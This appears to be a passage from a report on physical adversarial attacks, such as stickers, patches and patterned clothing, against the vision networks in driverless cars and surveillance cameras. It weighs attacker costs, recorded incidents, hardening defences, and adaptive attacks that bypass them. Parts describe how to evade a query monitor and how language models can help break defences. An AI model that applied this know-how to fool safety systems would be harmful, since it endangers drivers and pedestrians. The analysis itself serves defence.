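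These are good arguments, but the one about the stop sign overlooks that a bag also hides the sign from human drivers, one of whom will probably report it. A computed sticker affects only automated cars, so someone who wanted to discredit one company, or to keep a junction dangerous for weeks without anyone knowing why, would have a reason to prefer the sticker.

Gilmer and colleagues also object less to patches than to small changes to every pixel. They call the altered stop signs of 2017 far from subtle, but their main objection is that making them takes much more effort than covering the sign with a bag. Whether anybody would use a patch therefore depends on how much effort it takes.

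### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that economics drives both sides of computer security. A security measure rarely makes an attack impossible. It raises the attacker's costs, either by demanding more time and resources or by making failure more painful. Real attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Written as a formula, an attack is worthwhile if

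p · B > C + q · F

where p is the probability of success, B the benefit, C the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, q the probability of being caught and F the penalty. When several methods meet this condition, a rational attacker picks the one that leaves the largest surplus. A patch can thus be affordable, effective and still unattractive, because a hood or a bag gives the same benefit at a much lower cost.

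A system's designer estimates how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker. The designer then combines this likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and buys a countermeasure only if the risk justifies its price. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the 88 research papers they reviewed did not mention cost.

Papers that do measure the effort an attack takes often use a misleading measure. A common one is the number of queries, meaning how many inputs the attacker has to send to the target before one works. Apruzzese and colleagues checked it against data from a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten fake login pages so that none of seven detectors recognised them. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, but their attack took the most work. Two people spent 42 days on it, waited to see how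 others were doing, and drew on detailed knowledge of how web pages are built. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries and finished alone in 12 days. The fourth team sent 9,982, probably by an automated process that took little human effort.

The same paper uses Facebook's spam defences to show how many obstacles an attacker may face before reaching a network. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Networks examine the text or picture itself only after these checks. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer stopped him, so he doesn't know what to change.

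A street camera has no such layers in front of it, since anyone can walk past without an account. It does share one advantage with Facebook's system, which is that passers-by don't see the network's output.

### Recorded attacks on networks

To find out whether criminals use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then turned to a security company that uses image-recognition networks to look for phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords.

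In July 2022, the company's system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of these by eye until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined those closely. The criminals had altered the style of the impersonated company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped something in 20. Some pages left out the name or logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires computing a gradient.

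The researchers admit that they can't be certain how any page was made, because an educated guess and a computed pattern may look alike. The sample is also limited to pages about which the system was uncertain. An adversarial example that worked well would have made the system confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. The study therefore shows that criminals use simple tricks with some success, but it is much weaker evidence that they use nothing else.

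Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had described as practical or real-world attacks, mainly from a database kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In most of them, researchers attacked a product or a laboratory copy only to show that it could be done. They bypassed an antivirus program and a spam filter, copied a translation service, tricked a voice-recognition system, and stuck a printed pattern on a hat to avoid face recognition. In another case, security researchers found that a badly configured server had exposed a face recognition company's code.

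Only one of the eight was clearly a crime against a system that analyses images. Fraudsters in China obtained photographs of other people and used deepfake software, which relies on machine learning, to make the faces move like a live person's. They fed the video to a government face recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its own camera, and used the stolen identities to issue false tax invoices worth $77 million. The recognition network did roughly what it was built to do, matching a face that looked like the right person. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or registration in person would be a better safeguard than a more robust network.

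Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examined four cases. Three of them, the exposed server, the spam filter and the tax fraud, also appear in Raff and colleagues' list. Because the two reviews rest largely on the same few incidents, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had found separate ones.

### Access to the network

Kevin Eykholt led the 2017 experiment with stickers on stop signs. In 2024, he and his colleagues argued that researchers had become too lenient when judging new attacks, because they expect a new defence to withstand attackers who know everything about it but let people proposing a new attack assume whatever access they need.

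Their main example is a published attack on hospital software that looks for staff who open patients' records without good reason. The imagined attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the detection network's weights and at least 30 per cent of the week's roughly 82,500 record accesses, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 a week and would have to guess the rest. A member of the IT staff might have the necessary access, but could then switch off the detector or bypass it.

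Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers in their four cases could usually try as many inputs as they wanted, either on a service that answered every query or on their own copy. They regard this preparation as the weak point of an attack. In a laboratory test, they attacked a network that had been trained to resist small changes. The attack did not use the network's weights and took 72 queries on average, most of them nearly identical. A simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials. An attacker who sent enough harmless pictures in between almost always avoided detection, but this required many more queries and a correct guess about how far back the monitor looked.

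This helps companies that offer image recognition over the internet much more than it helps makers of cars or cameras, because an attacker can buy a car or camera and experiment at home, where nobody monitors the queries. Raff and colleagues similarly conclude from their eight cases that robust networks are most useful after a break-in has exposed the model, or when a company has to ship the model in a product that customers can take apart. The second situation applies to every car and to every camera that analyses images on the device. Extracting a network from a car's computer takes a specialist, but an attacker can also leave it in place, show the car's camera one pattern after another, and watch the display.

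A driverless taxi is better protected because the public can ride in one but can't buy one. The same is true of a surveillance system whose software runs on the operator's own server and isn't for sale. It is therefore reasonable to assume that attackers have access for only some of these products.

### Skill

Computing a physical pattern that fools a network takes expertise, and even researchers have produced patterns that failed when seen from the wrong distance or when tried on another network. In *Attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic threat models. In such models, the attacker may know neither the network nor the processing that precedes it, and can query the system only a few times.

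Errors that need no computation are easier to find. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and tested them on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Without using the network's weights or training data, Gilmer and colleagues needed no more than six attempts half the time to make it err, and the digits remained perfectly legible. Recognising digits is far simpler than finding pedestrians, but this experiment and the somersaulting Marines both show that someone who is free to make an obvious change has many options and can often find one that works by trial and error.

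The assumption about skill therefore holds for computed patterns and fails for attacks in general.

### Motive and the risk of being caught

Whether a computed pattern suits an attacker depends on their goal. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Aim and likely means against a car | Aim and likely means against surveillance | Would a computed pattern help? |
|---|---|---|---|
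| Vandal | Damage for its own sake, by hand | Breaks or paints over the camera | No, it is slow to make and does no visible damage |
| Protester | Stops cars in public view, with cones or by standing in front of them | Hides faces with masks and hoods | Seldom against cars, but a conspicuous pattern can be a statement against surveillance |
| Burglar | Little reason to attack | Avoids an alarm by covering up or by choosing an unwatched route | Perhaps, if he can test it first |
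| Targeted killer | Needs one particular car to crash at one moment | Wants to remain unidentified, with a disguise | Hardly, because too much depends on chance |
| State | Disrupts or discredits a whole fleet, perhaps by hacking it | Gets agents or soldiers past cameras repeatedly | Most likely of the five, since it has staff, money and time to test |

Vandals and protesters want people to see what they have done, so the hidden sticker that worries engineers would be useless to them. A killer using the sticker would need the right car to pass, its network to miss the sign, and another vehicle to arrive at the same moment. He has more direct means that depend on none of this.

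States are the main exception because they have the resources to pursue many lines of attack at once. For this reason, Raff and colleagues exempt governments from their advice against robust networks. A state may also want an effect that looks like a fault in the product, which a bag over a stop sign cannot provide. It might still prefer to break into the cars' software, which would give it more control than any sticker.

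Crude methods cost little, but they often carry a greater risk of being caught. A driverless taxi has cameras on all sides that film anyone who attacks it. Waymo reviews footage from its cars and sometimes alerts the police. *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) describes how such an alert in September 2026 led officers to stop a car and arrest two juveniles who had a loaded rifle. That case concerned passengers, but the outside cameras would be just as useful against someone attacking the car with a cone. Someone who puts up a poster or sticker at the roadside runs less risk, because they can be miles away by the time a car reaches it.

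A burglar, by contrast, is better off with a plain hood than with a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, even though the hood may be less effective against the detector. He has to be present while the pattern is in use, so if it fails, the alarm goes off and the camera records him in an unusual shirt, which is evidence of planning in a way that a hood is not.

### Why researchers study attacks that nobody uses

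Even if most attackers prefer tape, research on adversarial examples may still be worthwhile. In *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, Catherine Olsson describes two different justifications for it: an adversarial example may show what a real attacker would do, or it may pose an unsolved problem that researchers would learn from solving. Olsson writes that specialists usually know the difference, while journalists and policymakers often miss it. One reader who replied to her was less sure about the specialists. He noted that many papers present new kinds of adversarial example without explaining which purpose they serve, and wondered whether researchers claim practical relevance because they think reviewers expect it.

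Nicholas Carlini argues for the second justification in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk in which he shows an altered picture of a cat that a network labels as guacamole. He says that nobody will ever attack anyone this way, but that the picture illustrates a fundamental weakness of all machine-learning models, that one can easily make them perform badly in situations that do matter. Even Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust networks, think the research should continue, because it is a way to study what these networks learn and why.

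Goodfellow and his co-authors posed the small-change problem as an easily measured exercise and, according to Gilmer and colleagues, hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. So far that hasn't happened, since networks trained to resist one kind of small change often fail against another. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that the exercise itself remains largely unsolved. That ought to worry even an engineer who expects no attackers. If a decade of work has not produced a network that reliably ignores changes too small to see, nobody can claim to know which features of an image the network depends on, and an unlucky combination of shadows and road markings might trigger the same weakness.

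Goodfellow disagreed with part of the 2018 paper he co-wrote, and the paper includes his dissent. His co-authors measured security largely by how many errors a network makes on ordinary test images, since an attacker can always wait for an error. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, work every time and occur in many networks at once. An attacker can exploit a car that always misses stop signs with a particular sticker far more easily than one that misses one sign in a thousand for no discernible reason. He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is.

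By his argument, a proof that errors are easy to find matters to a manufacturer even before anyone exploits them, because the system is protected by attackers' preferences rather than by anything the manufacturer has built. Those preferences can change faster than the manufacturer can modify a fleet of cars.

### What the lack of reports can tell

Companies often infer from the lack of recorded attacks that there have been none. How good this inference is depends on how likely an attack is to be noticed, recognised as an attack and made public. If that probability is r and there have been n attacks, the chance that no report exists is

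(1 − r)ⁿ

If half of all successful attacks on cars became public, the chance of hearing about none of ten would be about one in a thousand. The share that becomes public could be very low for surveillance, where missed intruders seldom come to light. If only one successful evasion in a hundred became public, there would be a 37 per cent chance of hearing about none of 100.

The values of r are guesses, but the difference between the two uses is real. The lack of reports of computed patterns on roads is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare or don't work. In surveillance, many such attacks could have succeeded without being reported. The argument from cost is a better reason to think they are uncommon there too, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

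### What could make computed patterns worthwhile

Three developments would change the attacker's calculation, and all of them reduce the work per attack. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified example. Let D be the hours needed to develop a pattern, n the number of places where the attacker uses it, c the hours needed to put it up once, s its success rate and T the number of days it stays in place. The effort for each day of successful attack is

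(D/n + c) / (s · T)

Suppose covering a sign takes six minutes and works on every car for one day, until somebody removes the cover. A computed pattern might take 200 hours to develop and 12 minutes to put up, and work on 30 per cent of cars for 30 days before anyone notices it. That is equivalent to working on every car for nine days. Used in one place, the pattern takes about 22 hours of effort for each of those nine days, compared with six minutes a day for the cover. It takes less effort than covering signs only if the attacker uses it in at least 286 places.

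Such numbers are conceivable if one pattern works on a whole fleet. Cars of the same model usually run the same network, so a pattern tested on one of them will probably work on the rest. In that case s is close to 1, and the break-even point in the example falls to 72 places. The shared network also lets the manufacturer end the attack on every car with one software update, once it has noticed the attack. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining because a pattern computed for last quarter's network may not work on the next one.

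If somebody publishes a pattern, D drops to zero for everyone else. In the example, even a pattern that works on only 30 per cent of cars then takes little more than a minute of effort per effective day, which is less effort than the cover takes, from the first use. The people who print it need no skill and perhaps no more motive than a vandal. Published patterns already exist for public detectors, and some appear on clothes. None is publicly known to work reliably on a widely sold car or camera, and one that did would be much more serious than another paper about a laboratory network.

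AI systems that supply the skill would reduce D in a different way, by doing the developer's work. They already do some of it in published research. A language model proposed the phrases for Burbano and colleagues' attack with written signs, and an image generator designed the false road signs used by Ma and colleagues. *AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini and others published in 2025, tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The models broke most of the textbook-style defences but only a minority of those that came with real research code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better read as a lower limit on what an attacker could do now.

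Besides doing the programming, however, an attacker has to obtain the target or a good substitute, print the pattern, and test whether it works at the right distance and in the right light. An AI system can shorten this process by suggesting what to try next, but each physical trial takes as long as before. Such help would therefore be most useful to someone who owns the product he wants to fool and can test it in private, such as a burglar with the same model of camera as his neighbour.

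## Defences and what they cost

A developer worried about attacks could replace the deep network with another kind of detector or make the network harder to fool. The fourth premise in the argument for deployment is that the benefit exceeds the expected loss and that no substitute performs as well. Whether this holds depends on the drawbacks of these two options.

### Older detectors

Before deep learning, engineers chose by hand which features of an image a detector should use. A pedestrian detector that Dalal and Triggs published in 2005 divides the image into small cells, counts the edges that run in each direction in each cell, and passes the counts to a linear classifier.

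The Caltech Pedestrian Benchmark has been used to test both older detectors and deep networks on video filmed from a car in Los Angeles traffic. Its main measure is the share of pedestrians a detector misses, averaged over settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The 2005 detector misses about 68 per cent. By 2015, the best detectors with hand-designed features missed about 18 per cent, and a year later several deep networks missed fewer than 10 per cent. These figures are for single images, so they don't show how often a car would hit a pedestrian. But a developer who went back to the best older methods would have to accept roughly twice as many misses.

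The older methods can be fooled too. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles, called CV Dazzle, that hid a face from the standard face detector of the time. That detector compared the brightness of neighbouring areas, such as the eyes and the bridge of the nose, so dark and light make-up in the right places was enough to fool it. A linear classifier that works on edge counts is also easy to analyse, because an attacker can tell from its weights which edges to add or cover. Replacing the network would therefore make the system less accurate in everyday use without removing the weakness.

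### Training on attacks

The most common way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary images. It combines the attacker's search with the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the change δ that makes the loss L largest. The developer then looks for weights θ that keep even this worst loss small. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between the two searches:

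1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with several gradient steps, using the network's current weights, and keep every pixel within ε of its original value.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The attack has to be recalculated throughout training because the alterations that fool the network change each time its weights are adjusted. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that, with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

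Hardened networks also need more data. Bartoldson and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Their best network learned from 300 million artificial images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. It labelled 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range.

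They then estimated that, with more computing power, the success rate of this approach would level off at about 90 per cent, and that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. People also reached only about 90 per cent in a small test, because some of the altered images no longer looked like what their labels described. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, but even 90 per cent is far out of reach without better methods.

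### The price in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened networks with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and lowers a network's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. Its April 2026 edition gives these results for CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255:

| Network | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
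| Hardened by Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Hardening lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points, judging by the gap between the highest-ranked network and the best ordinary networks, which get 99.5 per cent of the images right. The gap in the table is only about one point, but the ordinary network there is a smaller, older design and had no artificial images to learn from. With 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the highest-ranked network on RobustBench gets 75.22 per cent of images right without an attack and 42.66 per cent under attack.

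In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for all 186 hardened networks on the leaderboard, because papers on hardening seldom include results for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 labels, hardened networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. An attacker in these tests could change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10.

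Mixing the outputs of an ordinary network and a hardened one reduces the accuracy lost through hardening. One such combination, MixedNUTS, correctly classifies 95.19 per cent of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 69.71 per cent under attack, but the computer has to run both networks on every image.

Tasks closer to driving and surveillance show the same conflict. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two networks that work out where a vehicle is by matching its camera image to stored pictures of streets, and limited the loss of ordinary accuracy to five points. Plain adversarial training exceeded this limit on both networks before it produced a usable result. A new method stayed within the limit and found the right place under attack in 47.3 per cent of cases on one network and 55.3 per cent on the other. Plain adversarial training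 eventually did slightly better under attack, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy.

For surveillance, *FrameShield* (2025) hardened a network that detects unusual events in video, and the network became less accurate when not under attack. A different training formula recovered a little of that accuracy but made the network noticeably easier to attack.

Detectors are harder to protect than classifiers because they must find each object as well as name it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, a detector that estimates whether an image is adversarial and adapts its calculations accordingly. RobustDet does better than two earlier forms of adversarial training on both ordinary and altered images, but its accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, is still at least 20 points lower on altered images than on ordinary ones.

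### Why the protection does not extend to patches

Adversarially trained networks learn to withstand small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch makes large changes in one place. A limit of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by about 3 per cent of the range from black to white. A network could withstand such changes by relying on a few areas of strong contrast, such as the white letters on a red stop sign, which a 3 per cent change can't hide but a sticker can. The training doesn't include changes as large as a sticker makes, and it may even lead the network to rely on features that a sticker can cover.

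In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained the detector YOLOv8 on different attacks on stop signs and tested each version against the other attacks. The original detector found 83.8 per cent of the signs attacked with the sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues developed in 2017. Training on small changes made with many gradient steps barely helped, raising the figure to 84.4 per cent. Training on single-step changes raised it to 87.6 per cent.

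Training on stickers lowered the detector's accuracy score against single-step changes from 72.7 to 40.8, so protecting it from one attack made it more vulnerable to another. *LipSSD* (2026) explains that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, size of change and loss formula, which may limit its use against unfamiliar attacks.

A developer can train a detector on images that contain adversarial patches, as *PBCAT* (2025) proposes. The training has to cover many patch shapes, positions and sizes, and a patch larger than any in the training set may still fool the detector.

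### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, whatever pattern the attacker uses. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, provides such a proof for classifiers attacked with a single patch. It masks parts of the image, because an attacker has no influence on what remains once a mask hides the whole patch.

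Suppose the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and the patch 32 by 32, about 2 per cent of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be large and numerous enough for at least one of them to cover it completely, wherever it lies. A grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 by 64 pixels, is sufficient. PatchCleanser then proceeds in two rounds:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks to the image in turn and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it reports that label.
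2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, leaves that mask in place and adds every mask in turn. If all these doubly masked images get the same label as the single mask gave, it reports that label. If no mask passes this test, it reports the most common label from the first round.

The guarantee holds for any image that, without a patch, the network would label correctly under every pair of masks. If a patch is added, one of the masks covers it, and with that mask in place the network gives the correct label even if a second mask is added. The 36 labels in the first round therefore cannot all be the same wrong label.

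If the first-round labels disagree, a mask that gave a wrong label fails the second round, because adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. The covering mask itself would pass. So PatchCleanser returns the correct label in the second round if it is in the minority, and no wrong label can displace it if it is the most common.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9 per cent of images when there was no attack, about one percentage point less than the unprotected network. For 62.1 per cent of images, it guaranteed a correct classification even if a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture was placed anywhere in it. Checking whether the guarantee applies to an image requires knowing the correct label, so a car's software could not check this for the sign in front of it.

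PatchCleanser also increases running time, because it runs the network at least 36 times for each image instead of once. A camera that records 20 images a second would need at least 720 runs a second. Each first-round mask whose result differs from the majority can require up to 36 more runs, so an attacker may slow the system down even without changing its answer.

The size limit is also strict. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a patch covering 2 per cent of the image measures about 11 centimetres on each side. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker, or two stickers that a single mask can't hide. Larger masks would cover more of the sign, so the network would fail on more ordinary images.

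Detection is harder to certify because the output is a list of boxes of unknown length, not one label that can be compared across masks. A mask can also hide an entire object. In a 1,920 by 1,080 image, a 2 per cent patch is about 204 pixels wide. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away is only 57 pixels tall, so a mask large enough to cover the patch could hide the pedestrian too. A missing box would then be weak evidence of an attack.

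DetectorGuard avoids part of this problem by using a robust classifier to look for signs of objects and raising an alert if the detector's boxes don't account for them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that this gives a formal guarantee against patches that hide objects, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The guarantee holds only for certain objects and for patches within the assumed limits, and it doesn't cover patches that make the detector report objects that aren't there. In 2026, *LipSSD* still described certified defences for detectors as at an early stage.

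### Checks while the system is running

Engineers traditionally certify safety-critical software by analysing every path the program can take and testing many inputs. Valentin (2022) explains in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that this is infeasible for a network with millions of intermediate calculations. He therefore combines safer design with checks for errors while the system is in use.

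One defence compares successive images, as a tracker does. It can catch an attack that works in only some images, but not a shirt that hides its wearer from the first image onward or a false sign that the detector reports in every image.

Another check compares sensors that measure different things, such as a camera and a lidar, and looks for disagreement. It has to tolerate ordinary errors. If the two sensors disagreed by chance in one of every 10,000 images, a system processing 20 images a second would raise about seven false alarms an hour. The system could wait until the sensors disagree several times in a row, but this gives an attacker more time. Designers must also decide what the car should do after an alarm. If it stops, an attacker who can trigger the alarm may be able to stop the car without fooling the detector.

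For surveillance, Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend several partial checks. Software can look for suspicious changes of identity, breaks in a person's track, and people who appear in the thermal image but not in the visible one. The researchers note that defences often fail when the camera, the distance or the type of sensor changes.

A third possible defence is to monitor the vehicle's behaviour. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, researchers drove small robot cars along a track in 13-second trials, with ten trials for each attack. Each trial included five seconds of normal driving and eight under attack. The researchers recorded how far the steering departed from normal, how long the computer took to process each image, and how many images it handled per second.

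The attacks differed in how they affected computing load and steering. When the attack software altered the camera images in many gradient steps, processing time rose by 3,360 per cent and the number of images per second fell by 68.5 per cent. When the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track, steering departed from normal by 0.27 on the car's steering scale, but the computing load hardly changed. Manipulating the steering commands directly also had little effect on the load, but it caused a larger steering departure of 0.72.

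Most of these attacks assume that someone has already broken into the car's software. The computing load was heavy because the car's own computer had to calculate the attack. An attacker who prints a patch does the calculation beforehand, so monitoring the computing load would not detect the patch, nor would it detect the projected lines. Only the steering would reveal the attack, and the researchers measured its deviation by comparing it with undisturbed runs on the same track. A car on an unfamiliar road has no such runs for comparison.

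### Five options on OpenPilot and YOLOv8

Besides YOLOv8, Chen and colleagues tested defences on the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They placed computed patterns on that car in recorded video. The table shows the network's average error in distance under the strongest attack, with a plus sign where it overestimated the distance. It also shows how many stop signs YOLOv8 found under the sticker attack.

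| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Stop signs found | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | 83.8% | – |
| Blurring | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | 83.6% | about 20 ms |
| Random changes to the image | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | 81.3% | about 20 ms |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | 89.0% | none |
| Image reconstruction | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 90.0% | 1–2 s |

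The random changes, which included resizing the image and adding borders or noise, helped at close range but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking. Image reconstruction used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures, to remove the attack. It gave good results but took one to two seconds, which is far too long because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 to 28 metres in that time.

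Training on a mixture of attacks gave the network a serious new fault, although it looks like the best choice in the table and Chen and colleagues consider it a straightforward and effective defence. With random noise, which resembles the effect of darkness or bad weather, the retrained network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres on average. The original network was off by 0.14 metres. A developer who looked only at the attack results would have missed this fault, which could appear on an ordinary night.

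The figures are averages in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so a small average error doesn't prove that individual estimates were accurate. The researchers also prepared the attack images in advance and apparently did not recompute them for each defence, so the tests represent only an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can search for a pattern that works despite it. If the system resizes each image at random, for example, the attacker can average over many random sizes during the search, just as expectation over transformation averages over distances and angles.

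Many defences have failed this kind of test. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to calculate. The researchers calculated the gradients another way, which broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. RobustBench lists later examples, including a network hardened with k-Winners-Take-All that scored 18.5 per cent under the standard attacks but only 7.4 per cent under an attack adapted to it.

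Defences against patches have a similar record. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Attacks adapted to the defences could largely bypass them. Defences that used complex or random models, or that relied on properties common to all patches, held up better.

They also found that success in locating patches is a poor guide to whether a defence works, that is, whether the detector finds the attacked object again. A program may locate a patch on a pedestrian's chest perfectly and black it out, yet leave too little of the pedestrian visible for the detector to recognise a person.

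Despite these results, a defence may still be useful if a burglar doesn't know which one a camera uses, but a developer who counts on this is again relying on secrecy.

### How common attacks must be before hardening saves lives

A hardened detector would save some pedestrians from attacks and overlook others whom the original would have detected. Let q be the share of encounters with pedestrians in which somebody uses an attack. In the other encounters, hardening raises the miss rate by d. Under attack, it lowers the miss rate from a₀ to a₁. Not every miss causes a collision, so let r₀ be the share of additional ordinary misses that do and r₁ the share of misses under attack that do. If collisions are equally deadly in both cases, hardening saves lives when

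q · (a₀ − a₁) · r₁ > (1 − q) · d · r₀

All the numbers here are illustrative assumptions. Suppose an attack makes the original detector miss 80 per cent of pedestrians and the hardened one 30 per cent. The table shows how common attacks must be before the hardened detector is the better choice. The middle column assumes that misses are equally dangerous with and without an attack. The last column assumes that 1 per cent of ordinary misses cause a collision but 50 per cent of misses during an attack do, because a patch can hide someone throughout the car's approach, while a tracker or another sensor makes up for most ordinary misses.

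| Additional ordinary misses | Misses equally dangerous | Misses under attack 50 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 attack in about 50 encounters | 1 in about 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in about 500 | 1 in about 25,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in about 50,000 | 1 in about 2.5 million |

If a fleet has ten million such encounters a year and hardening adds one miss per 1,000, the 10,000 additional misses would cause about 100 collisions under the assumptions in the last column. Hardening would prevent that many collisions only if the fleet were attacked about 400 times a year. If a miss caused by an attack were no more dangerous than any other miss, it would take about 20,000 attacks. No attack of this kind on a driverless car is publicly known, so it would be hard to persuade a developer to expect either number.

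Hardening is easier to justify if it causes very few additional misses. With one additional miss in 100,000 encounters, and under the assumptions in the last column, hardening this fleet would break even at about four attacks a year. The benefit would be smaller if attackers switched to another method. If half of them did so and caused as much harm, attacks would have to be about twice as common for hardening to break even.

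A developer can also run a hardened detector alongside the original, so that the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. This avoids the additional misses but requires more computing and causes more false alarms.

For a surveillance camera, the calculation should include only intruders, because overlooking an employee or a passer-by does no harm. q is then the proportion of intruders who wear an adversarial pattern. Suppose hardening makes the camera miss two more of every 100 intruders without a pattern, but 50 fewer of every 100 with one. Hardening would be worthwhile once about one intruder in 26 wore a pattern, even if almost nobody else who passed the camera did.

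## How safety records, risk ratings and law weigh the threat

Nobody knows how many attacks a fleet of driverless cars should expect, so companies that want to justify deploying one usually start with crashes, which they can count. Their engineers rate possible attacks separately, by feasibility and harm. Regulators and courts then decide what a company must do about the attacks and who pays if one succeeds.

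### The crash record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mainly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
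|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction was greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88, probably because careful driving can't stop other drivers from running into the car.

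The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Waymo calculated these results itself, although it used public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, provides an independent check. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes of driverless and test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even the slightest contact, which human drivers seldom do. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a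 reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes would have been reported.

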